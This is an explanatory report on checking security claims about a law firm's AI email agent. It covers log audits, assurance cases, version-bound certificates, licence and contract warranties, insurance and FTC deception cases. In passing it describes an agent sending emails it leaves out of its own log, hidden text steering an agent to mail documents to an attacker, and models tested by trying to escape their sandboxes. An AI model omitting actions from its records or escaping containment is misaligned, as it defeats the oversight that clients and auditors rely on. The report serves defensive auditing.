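In state B, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and fingerprint. This match is solid evidence for this email, but the auditor needs a similar match for every other delivery in March to support the claim.

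In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March, after someone using the user's account confirmed it in the chat window. P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the server's log contains none for this email. If the log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. It does not establish whether the user meant to send the email.

In state D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log during a storage migration. The lost part may have included a grant for the email, so Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

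In state E, the signature on the agent's log is valid, but the gateway recorded one more email from the agent's account than the log lists. The agent may have sent it by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could avoid this uncertainty in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

### Why support needs three conditions

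Zhao also proves that, under an explicit model, no auditor can find such a claim supported unless the evidence meets certain conditions. In the model, the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent them. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

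The proofs compare two possible histories of the same month. Suppose the claim is true in one and false in the other, but the auditor has the same records in both. A sound rule must then return "undecidable", because either other verdict would be wrong in one history.

A claim should name a record kept independently of the agent. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and left it out, so an auditor who has only this log can't confirm that every email was approved. A gateway log would include the third email.

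To check that a person authorized an action, others need an independent record that ties the approval to the action's arguments. If the gateway records every email but only the agent's own chat window records the approvals, the independent records are the same whether or not a person approved a particular email. The problem also arises if the server records the approved recipient but not the attachment, because the agent could have attached the whole folder instead of the one approved document.

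A claim about an agent's log should address whether the log is complete as well as whether its entries are unaltered. In a hash chain, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Signatures and hash chains can reveal changes to existing entries if an outsider holds a copy of the fingerprints. But if the agent sends an email and never logs it, no existing entry changes, so the log still passes every check. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

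The experiment included fabricated entries, but Zhao's model excludes them by assumption. The impossibility results still hold without that assumption, because an agent that can also invent entries only makes the auditor's task harder. But contradictions become less certain, because in state C the auditor relies partly on the agent's own log to establish that the agent sent the email. Few firms, though, would have a reason to invent evidence against themselves.

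The model's definition of independence may matter more to a client, because the gateway and the server are independent of the team that runs the agent but still belong to the firm. A client who distrusts the whole firm would need records from outside it, such as those from the recipients' mail servers or copies of the log's fingerprints held by another company.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. Nobody has tested the method on a real agent. Zhao suggests planting known violations, deleting some of the records and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict.

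### An assurance case for the same agent

A client deciding whether to send the firm documents in June needs a reason to expect that the agent will follow the policy then. An assurance case can provide that reason, which an audit of March can't do by itself. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the best-known kind, the safety case, to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

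Suppose that after the March audit, the firm makes the gateway check each permission before delivery, as Zhao recommends. A short assurance case for the new design could look like this:

- **Main claim:** The agent sends no attachment to an outside email address unless a person has approved that recipient and attachment.
- **Argument:** Email can leave only through the gateway, the gateway requires a permission, and the server issues one only after a person approves.
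  - **Claim 1:** All the agent's email goes through the gateway.
    - Evidence: the network rules, and weekly attempts to send email by other routes.
    - Remaining doubt: a new tool could open a route that nobody has tried.
  - **Claim 2:** The gateway delivers an attachment to an outside address only with a matching permission.
    - Evidence: a review of the code, and 15,000 blocked test messages of 400 kinds.
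    - Remaining doubt: an unusual address format could confuse the check.
  - **Claim 3:** The server issues a permission only after a signed-in person approves.
    - Evidence: tests of the server, and a record of everyone with access to its signing key.
    - Remaining doubt: an attacker could steal a user's login.

The explicit argument makes this more useful than a folder of test results. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of a safety case for attaching evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. In the firm's case, the 15,000 blocked messages support claim 2 only if somebody can explain why an attacker's messages would not be very different from these.

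Bloomfield and Rushby estimate how much a good argument adds to testing. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50%. If engineers are already 95% confident, from examining the design, that it has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. These estimates assume that future conditions resemble past ones, but an attacker may deliberately change the conditions.

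Kapusta and colleagues point out that nobody can establish that a system is entirely free of risk, so somebody also has to accept the remaining doubts. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner. In British practice, the risk owner keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. At the firm, the risk owner could be a partner who decides whether the danger of a stolen login justifies buying hardware security keys for everyone.

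### Cases that only confirm

People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe anyway.

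Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They discuss similar objections from AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer may stop testing once it has one compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to badly made cases. In established practice, engineers start looking for hazards while designing the system and keep revising the safety case until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues accept part of the criticism, though, because many AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe on the grounds that tests found no problem with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not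 just because they passed a final test.

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to argue against a case as well as for it. They also want the case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could overturn its conclusion. This approach counters confirmation bias well if the reviewers are free to object, but a buyer who receives only the finished document can't tell whether anyone did. It would help to ask for a list of the objections and what the developer changed in response. If there were no objections, the review was probably not very demanding.

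*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models explain in this way why their systems are safe enough. The proposal excludes companies that build products on those models, as many agent developers do. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

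### Five common phrases, rewritten

The table turns five common phrases into claims about the firm's agent. The details are invented, and a real claim would also name exact versions and dates.

| Phrase | Property | Scope | Assumptions | Evidence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sandboxed" | Programs the agent starts can connect only to the mail gateway and the document store | The agent's production machines, in their current configuration | The virtual machine works correctly; neither service forwards other requests | Attempts from inside to reach an outside server, and that server's log | Any change to the network or either service, or after 30 days |
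| "Prompt-injection proof" | A named attacker got the agent to request a forbidden email in 3 of 100 scenarios | One model, prompt and set of tools, with up to 200 attempts per scenario | Real attackers are no more capable or persistent than the one in the test | Full test report, with the attacks available to reviewers | Any change to the model, prompt or tools, or after three months |
| "Formally verified" | The approval check accepts an external email only with a valid permission for its recipient and contents | The check's source code, but not the mail server or the agent | The compiler and processor work correctly; the signing key is secret; the address list is accurate | A published specification and a proof that others can rerun | Any change to the code, or if an assumption turns out to be false |
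| "Independently audited" | A named auditor found a matching approval for each of 40 sampled emails | Emails the agent sent from January to June | The auditor drew the sample from a complete list | The auditor's report, including any exceptions | Covers only those six months |
| "Every action is logged" | Every external email is in both the agent's log and the gateway's, with its recipient and attachment fingerprint | Emails the agent sent in March | No email can bypass the gateway | A comparison of the two logs in both directions | Covers only March |

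"Prompt-injection proof" cannot be reworded honestly without weakening the claim. To promise something about every email, the firm would have to make a different claim, such as the one in the "formally verified" row.

A claim that an agent is "sandboxed" should list the connections the sandbox permits, since almost every useful agent has some. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now tests its research systems by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them, which is a much harder test than checking whether one outside address is reachable.

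The firm has to replace "every action" with a class of actions that something other than the agent also records. The log entries also need enough detail. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but does not require its arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet the draft's minimum and still be useless for checking the firm's claim. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

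The expiry column is easy to forget, but Kapusta and colleagues say it is essential to recheck an AI system at regular intervals or after certain events.

### Certificates tied to one version

Software can enforce some expiry conditions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" that records an agent's permitted actions, the scenarios testers ran, the result of each, a verdict and a date. A cryptographic signature ties the certificate to fingerprints or version numbers for the agent's code, its model and the description of industry rules behind the tests. If any of these changes, the certificate is no longer valid.

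This would prevent a developer from presenting April's results as evidence about October's agent, but it would not improve April's tests. An agent is rated "Approved" if it passes at least 95% of the scenarios, so it could fail 50 out of 1,000, and one of those failures could be sending an unapproved email. A buyer would have to read the individual results to find out.

There is still little evidence for the scheme. Tuan and Sanyal describe the certificate's main properties as design requirements that their pilot study did not validate, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95% threshold. They also require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the scenarios from their own method covered an average of 48.3% of a 125-requirement checklist. When run against agents with planted faults, these scenarios exposed only 40% of the faults. A language model judged the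 results, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes certificates that name an agent's model and contain a single fingerprint of its complete set of tools, including their versions and permissions. Whenever the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes the fingerprint and refuses the request if the fingerprint has changed. If someone gave the firm's agent a calendar tool that could send attachments through another server, the agent would lose its access until a person authorised the new set of tools. Zhou reports that the system detected all seven attack scenarios in an end-to-end test, with no false alarms.

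A certificate that names a model does not prove that the model produced a given answer. To check this, Zhou suggests hardware attestation, or rerunning some requests and comparing the outputs. Even if 300 reruns all match, a different model could still have produced up to about 1% of the answers, by the rule of three. The comparison also works better for some models than others, because models differ in how consistently they repeat an answer. Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in this consistency among nine models.

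The fingerprint deliberately leaves out whatever the agent reads or remembers, so a document with hidden instructions does not change it. The certificate can also miss changes to the tools. Zhou takes the fingerprint from the source code for open-source tools, but only from a public description of the tool's name, version and interface for closed-source ones. If the calendar tool's provider began copying attachments to another company without changing that description, the fingerprint would still match and the agent would keep its access.

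## What do licences and contracts promise about security?

Others can check a security claim if it is worded precisely. If the claim is false, the licence or contract that came with the software determines whether anyone owes the firm money. Its terms may promise far less than the developer's website.

### Free software comes "as is"

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software without paying, as long as they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) divides the licence's closing paragraph into a warranty disclaimer and a limitation of liability. Under the disclaimer, the software's authors supply it "as is" and promise nothing about how well it works. Under the limitation, they owe nothing for any loss, whether the user sues for breach of contract or on another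 ground such as negligence. *War on License Notices* (2020) quotes the wording that makes the limitation this broad, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise".

A firm could therefore read Microsoft's statement that the toolkit addresses all ten OWASP risks, lose a client's documents through one of them, and have no claim against Microsoft under the licence. The project described its packages as "production-quality" and also as a public preview, according to notes from May 2026 in jc-aiwiki's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, but neither description changes the licence.

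The other common licence for agent frameworks, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*, has a similar disclaimer, which applies unless the law requires otherwise or the parties agree otherwise in writing. Section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may still impose liability. Under section 9, a company that redistributes the software may offer a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the other contributors against any resulting claims. A buyer who wants a warranty for a free framework can therefore pay such a company for one, but would have a claim only against that company.

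Without a paid warranty, the firm can rely on its permission to use the code and on what it learns by reading and testing the exact version it installs. The disclaimer is not a sign of poor quality, since seL4, which has a machine-checked proof, also comes under a free licence without a warranty.

### When a sales statement becomes a promise

Suppose a developer sells the firm its mail gateway, and the salesperson writes in an email, "Our gateway rejects every external email that nobody has approved." In the US, this could be an express warranty, meaning a promise or statement of fact about the product that becomes part of the deal. The salesperson doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. An implied warranty is one the law adds without anybody stating it, such as a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

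Puffery is praise too vague to be a promise. jc-aiwiki gives the toolkit's tagline as "Ship agents to production without losing sleep", and a customer who sued over that line would be unlikely to win damages. The claim "Our agent is secure" is harder to classify. Courts are more likely to treat a statement as a warranty the more specific and checkable it is, which gives cautious sellers a reason to stay vague.

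Most US states have adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods. It lets a seller exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is", but a general disclaimer does not cancel an express warranty if the two cannot reasonably be reconciled. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software but are less consistent about online services.

An entire-agreement clause usually protects the seller better. It makes the written contract replace whatever the parties told each other beforehand. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), for example, "supersede all other understandings or agreements between the parties regarding the Services". In a US court, such a clause will often keep a salesperson's email out of the contract. The buyer may still be able to sue for fraud if the salesperson knew a statement in the email was false, although states differ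 on when they allow this.

Under English law, even if the email is not a term of the contract, the firm may have a claim for misrepresentation if the email made a false statement of fact that persuaded it to sign. A seller can exclude this liability only in clear words, and the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the exclusion to be reasonable. Nobody can exclude liability for their own fraud. In 2010, the High Court found that the IT company EDS had won a contract from the broadcaster BSkyB by dishonestly claiming to have properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract had an entire-agreement clause and a £30 million cap on liability, but the cap did not apply to fraud, and EDS's owner later settled for £318 million.

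The EU has no general contract law for dealings between businesses, so the limits on excluding liability depend on the member state. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongdoing. EU law gives individuals more protection. A new directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability under the directive for injuries, damaged property or destroyed private data. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a business, and a law firm could not claim compensation under it for a leak of its clients' documents.

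The firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by copying the salesperson's sentence into the contract before it signs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers

The companies that supply the models make some real promises in their written contracts with paying customers. The table dates each term because the companies revise them often. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that a newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so a current customer needs to check the May 2025 terms against it. Anthropic's current commercial terms are dated 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by 21 October 2026. The entries from May 2024 come from an earlier version.

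| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Services match their documentation in all material respects (May 2025) | No promise; services come "as is" (May 2024) |
| Security | OpenAI follows a separate list of security measures (May 2025) | Anthropic protects confidential information with at least reasonable care (May 2024) |
| Use of the agent or its output | User answers for the agent's actions (November 2026) | Customer decides whether outputs are suitable and need human review (May 2024) |
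| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only (May 2025) | Intellectual property claims only (May 2024) |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months (May 2025) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months (June 2025) |
| Beta features | No liability (2026) | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less (November 2026) |

OpenAI's promise about documentation is the most useful one for a customer with a security complaint. If the documentation describes a safeguard and the safeguard does not work as described, the customer can claim a breach of warranty. A claim based on a blog post would be weaker. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* made the same promise but refused to warrant that use of the services would be "uninterrupted, error free, or secure".

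OpenAI's November 2024 list of security measures includes single sign-on, multi-factor authentication and reviews of who can reach customer data. These controls protect data on OpenAI's own systems, which is narrower coverage than a buyer might expect. Hidden text could make a customer's agent email a folder to an attacker even if all of them worked.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), as updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions of "dots" and related agent features, for the content these share, and for oversight that suits the task. ConductAtlas dates the change to 30 September. A forum copy of a notice from the hosting company Vercel makes customers responsible for reviewing and authorising what its AI features do.

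This makes sense when a user gives an agent too much access. It is harder to defend when an attacker's text causes the action, because the user may have had no warning and cannot inspect the model. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for prompt injection. The providers have a case too, because they can't see how each customer has configured an agent, and a customer who pays a few thousand dollars a year may put millions at risk.

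An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim by a third party. Both companies give one if somebody alleges that their services infringe intellectual property rights, but not if an agent leaks a client's documents. The May 2025 agreement also requires the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim against OpenAI related to an application that the customer built. The cap does not apply to either side's indemnities, so the customer could owe far more than its fees.

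Suppose the firm paid OpenAI $24,000 last year, and a breach of the security measures costs the firm $400,000, mostly in lost business. The May 2025 agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits but allows them for this kind of breach. The cap still applies, so the firm can recover at most $24,000 unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's current terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap direct losses.

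Beta features, which can include agent features, have even less protection. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI does not put them through the same security measures and audits as its other services. ConductAtlas quotes the no-liability clause from a 2026 copy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or less.

### A warranty the developer could honour

The firm has more room to negotiate with the developer of its gateway. It could ask for a warranty like this:

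> Version 4.2 of the gateway, configured as in Schedule B, will reject every email to an external address unless the authorization server has issued a valid grant for that recipient and those exact contents.

Schedule B would define "external address", list the settings and network rules, and specify which logs count as evidence. The table compares this warranty with the sentence "The agent is secure", assuming the contract also included it.

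| Event | "The agent is secure" | Gateway warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway delivers an email without a grant | Probably a breach, if the sentence is a promise at all | Breach |
| Tired user approves the wrong attachment | Arguable | No breach |
| Agent leaks a key through a DNS lookup | Probably a breach, if the sentence is a promise at all | No breach |
| Agent misstates a settlement offer in a summary | Arguable | No breach |
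| Administrator changes a setting listed in Schedule B, and an email escapes | Arguable | No breach |

The first sentence might cover more events, but the firm would have to persuade a judge or arbitrator that it was more than puffery and then argue about what "secure" means. The developer would reply that no software is perfectly secure and that the firm knew this. To prove a breach of the gateway warranty, the firm needs only the gateway's record of a delivery, a complete server log with no matching grant, and proof of the version and settings. It should keep a dated fingerprint of the configuration, because the developer will probably start by suggesting that somebody changed it.

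The narrow warranty leaves the firm without a remedy for the DNS leak. The firm could ask for a second warranty covering the sandbox's permitted connections, or accept the risk of such leaks.

Damages for breach of warranty normally aim to put the buyer in the position it would have been in if the promise had been true. If the gateway costs $50,000 a year and an unapproved email costs the firm $400,000, a cap on damages of one year's fees leaves the firm with $350,000 of the loss. The parties could agree a higher cap for this warranty alone. A cap of five years' fees, for example, would reduce the firm's share to $150,000. They could also require the developer to fix the fault within ten days and, if it doesn't, allow the firm to end the contract and get a refund.

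A refund clause can become useless, for instance if the developer never manages a repair. Article 2 lets a buyer turn to the ordinary remedies when the agreed one fails to serve its "essential purpose". OpenAI's 2025 terms and Anthropic's 2024 terms both apply their liability caps even in that case.

The warranty is strict because one bad delivery breaks it, however careful the developer was. By promising that every run will comply, the developer accepts the risk that its tests missed something. That risk is lower for a developer with a proof or a thorough evaluation of the check than for one with a few tests, so a developer's willingness to accept a high liability cap is some evidence of its confidence.

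### Audits, notices and certificates

A warranty is of little use if the firm never learns about a breach. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers a confidential copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year if they ask in writing. The firm could ask its gateway developer for more, such as permission to attack a test copy and access to the logs after an incident. A large provider is unlikely to let every customer inspect its systems, but a developer with a dozen customers might agree.

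The firm should also set deadlines for notices. It could require the developer to report a suspected unapproved delivery within 24 hours, name the affected versions and preserve the logs. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* show what a powerful buyer asks for. If a supplier's breach of the measures causes an incident, the supplier must reimburse some of OpenAI's costs, such as legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to the limits in its contract. A small customer can draw on the same measures when it negotiates.

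Changes to a model or service need a separate notice clause. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI emails customers if an update materially reduces what a service does, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. If an update materially weakens the security measures, the five days run from the update, and the clause does not require an email. A customer who isn't watching for changes could lose the right to leave before noticing one. Neither clause clearly covers a new model that does everything the old one did but follows hidden instructions more often. The firm could ask for 30 days' notice of any new model, continued access to the old version for a period, and new test results.

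A contract can also require a certificate, but it should name the product and the report the firm expects, since a SOC 2 report may leave out the agent. The clause could require an AIUC-1 certificate that covers the gateway and agent listed in Schedule B, require the quarterly test results, and let the firm end the contract if the certificate lapses. In a contract under English law, the firm could make the certificate requirement a "condition", a term whose breach lets the other side end the contract however small the damage.

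### Insurance

If the developer has little money, a high liability cap is worth only what the developer's insurer will pay. The contract can require minimum cover and a copy of the policy, but the firm should read the exclusions. Many liability policies don't cover liability that arises only because the insured promised more in a contract than the law required, and the gateway warranty could be such a promise. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard exclusions for generative AI that US insurers can add to general liability policies.

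A company can also lose its own insurance by making an untrue statement about its security. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. After the manufacturer suffered a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers sued, alleging that the company had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall. The company agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A firm that tells its insurer "a person approves every external email" takes a similar risk if nobody has checked that this is true.

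### Selling to the US government

An untrue statement about security is most dangerous for a company when the US government is paying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees and other private parties can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, and they are often better placed than the buyer to know that a statement is false.

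The Department of Justice has announced a series of settlements over cybersecurity:

| Company and date | Amount | What it allegedly misstated |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022 | $9 million | Its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in defence and space contracts |
| Verizon Business Network Services, September 2023 | $4.1 million | That a service connecting agencies to the internet had all the required controls |
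| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Its score for a set of required controls, reported as 104 when an outside assessor found −142 |
| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8 million | That the software in its gene-sequencing machines followed security standards |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | $875,000 | A score of 98 for a computing environment that, according to the government, did not exist |

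None of these cases concerned an AI agent, and a settlement is not a court's finding that the allegations were true. But the Illumina case resembles a claim about an agent framework because it concerned the security of a product, not just of the company's own computers. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A commercial customer, by contrast, would usually need to have suffered a loss before a lawsuit was worth the cost.

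MORSECORP's case shows the danger of leaving a claim uncorrected. The assessor reported the much lower score in July 2022, but the company did not correct its figure until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. An agent developer who sells to an agency could face the same problem by leaving "sandboxed" in a compliance document after learning that the sandbox can be escaped.

Federal contract clauses written for AI are newer and deal only partly with security. In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In a second memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), it told them to include contract terms requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agent could meet all these requirements and still follow instructions hidden in an email.

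Two other measures deal more directly with the security of the product. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to write it into contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for other agencies, proposed a clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The proposed clause binds nobody until it is in a contract, so a developer has to check each award. If a clause requires the developer to certify that an agent has certain safeguards, a false certification could lead to a claim under the same Act as the one against Illumina.

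## When is an unsupported security claim deceptive marketing?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act on a misleading security claim even if the software came "as is", because a licence does not bind the government, even if it leaves users with no legal claim against the developer.

### The test for deception

In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for calling a company's marketing deceptive:

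- The company makes a representation, omits something or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead.
- The person it is likely to mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect that person's choice.

The FTC does not have to show that any customer was misled or that the company intended to mislead anyone. It presumes that explicit claims are material.

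Whether an interpretation of a claim is reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, so a developer writing for security engineers can leave more unexplained than one advertising to law firms. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. An engineer who reads "sandboxed" may ask which connections the sandbox permits, while a law firm partner may conclude that nothing can get out.

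Accurate details further down the page may not correct a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. Standard disclaimers may not help either. A developer who overstates a product in a launch announcement therefore can't count on a separate list of limitations to correct the overstatement.

The FTC, like contract law, generally ignores puffery, but context can change how buyers understand a phrase. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take this literally. The FTC disagreed because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

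### Evidence before the claim

The FTC (1984) also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before publishing it. It reasons that an objective claim implies the company has some grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company can therefore break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. If a developer announces in March that its gateway stops every unapproved email but doesn't test it until May, good results do not undo the violation, although the FTC may decide the case is no longer worth bringing.

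If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company needs at least that support. If it doesn't, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. Experts' views could be decisive for claims about prompt injection. After Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences, an expert witness might well say that testing with fixed attacks is not enough.

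Approval from an industry's own regulatory body does not automatically protect a company from the FTC. A commercial certificate such as AIUC-1 would presumably give no more protection.

### Zoom, GoDaddy and Nomad

Three FTC cases allege false statements about security, which makes them closer precedents for agent frameworks than cases about AI products that performed worse than advertised. The allegations come from the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), *GoDaddy Complaint* and *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.* (doing business as Nomad).

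| Company | Words in its marketing | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, video calls | "End-to-end, 256-bit encryption" | Zoom's servers held keys that could unlock meetings, and the encryption was 128-bit |
| GoDaddy, web hosting | "Award-winning security" | Administrators could log in without multi-factor authentication until 2020, and the main equipment inventory covered about 15,000 of 450,000 devices |
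| Nomad, transfers between blockchains | "Security-first"; "We're secure... period" | Nomad tested its code inadequately and had no switch to stop suspicious transfers |

Zoom's claims had definite technical meanings. End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can decrypt it, so storing the keys on Zoom's servers made the claim false, whether or not Zoom ever used them. An agent developer who advertised a framework as "formally verified" when no proof existed would be open to a similar charge of deception.

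GoDaddy's claims were vaguer. The FTC argued that its advertisements, which also promised round-the-clock monitoring, implied "reasonable and appropriate measures" against intruders. The agency did not argue about whether the company had won any awards. According to the complaint, an intruder had been in the shared hosting system for six months before an outside firm found the damage, and none of GoDaddy's own tools had raised an alarm.

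Nomad's case most resembles the failures of agent frameworks. In June 2022, Nomad added code in response to a security audit but did not test it properly. The code let people withdraw assets without authorisation, and in August hackers emptied the service of about $186 million within hours. Nomad's tests had mostly covered the "happy path", checking that the program accepted valid messages but not that it rejected certain invalid ones. The firm's developer would make the same mistake if it tested only whether approved emails arrive. Nomad could also have truthfully advertised its audit while running code the auditor had never seen.

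Nomad's chief executive privately described the product as a free interface to a protocol that might have bugs, and another executive agreed that there were "no guarantees of safety". Free software licences often include similar disclaimers. The FTC cited the executives' remarks as evidence that the company knew its public claims were overstated.

All three orders forbid further misrepresentations about security and require a security programme with independent assessments every two years. Zoom's order lasts 20 years and Nomad's lasts 10, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders*. The FTC announced that GoDaddy must also not misstate its compliance with any security programme run by a government, self-regulatory or standard-setting body. The FTC's proposed order for Nomad required it to return the recovered money it still held. Once such an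 order is final, each violation can cost up to $51,744.

These are settlements, so they show what the FTC is willing to challenge but not how a court would have ruled. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *GoDaddy told to up security practices by FTC*, GoDaddy stressed that it admitted no fault. Illusory neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

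FTC commissioners disagreed about whether such orders are strong enough. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that Zoom paid nothing and that the settlement did nothing for small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. The majority replied that a court would probably not grant more and that users needed protection immediately. The FTC (2021) finalised the order by three votes to two. A client of the firm can expect an FTC order to change a supplier's future conduct, not to compensate the client for a leak. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let some buyers sue.

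The FTC can act against a developer for poor security even if the developer makes no security claims. In the GoDaddy and Nomad cases, the FTC also called the poor security itself an unfair practice, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

### AI claims and business buyers

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of cases against companies that used AI to "supercharge deceptive or unfair conduct". According to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026), there were more than a dozen cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do. Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, and sophisticated buyers get the same protection as consumers, according to the article. The FTC may therefore also act against agent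 developers who sell only to companies.

The FTC has also charged companies for supplying others with misleading sales material, under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities". If a framework's developer gives a consultancy slides falsely claiming that the agent cannot leak documents, and the consultancy shows them to law firms, the FTC could act against both companies.

The closest AI case to prompt injection concerns facial recognition. IntelliVision claimed that its software could not be fooled by a photo or video, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate support for the claim. The final order, approved 5–0 in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about how well the software detects such tricks unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing". Like a photo held up to a camera, hidden text in a document can be an input designed to get past a check,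 so a developer who advertises an agent as "injection-proof" should expect the FTC to ask for the tests.

### What the Rytr decision changed

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC accused it of giving users the means to write fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering a review-writing service. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set this one aside. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know users would break the law.

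The decision makes it less likely that the FTC will pursue an agent developer merely because customers could use the agent for fraud. It doesn't similarly protect a developer who makes false claims about the agent. The FTC announced the Nomad settlement in the same month. It also acted against three companies that had advertised "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted ads using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists. The proposed orders require one company to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.

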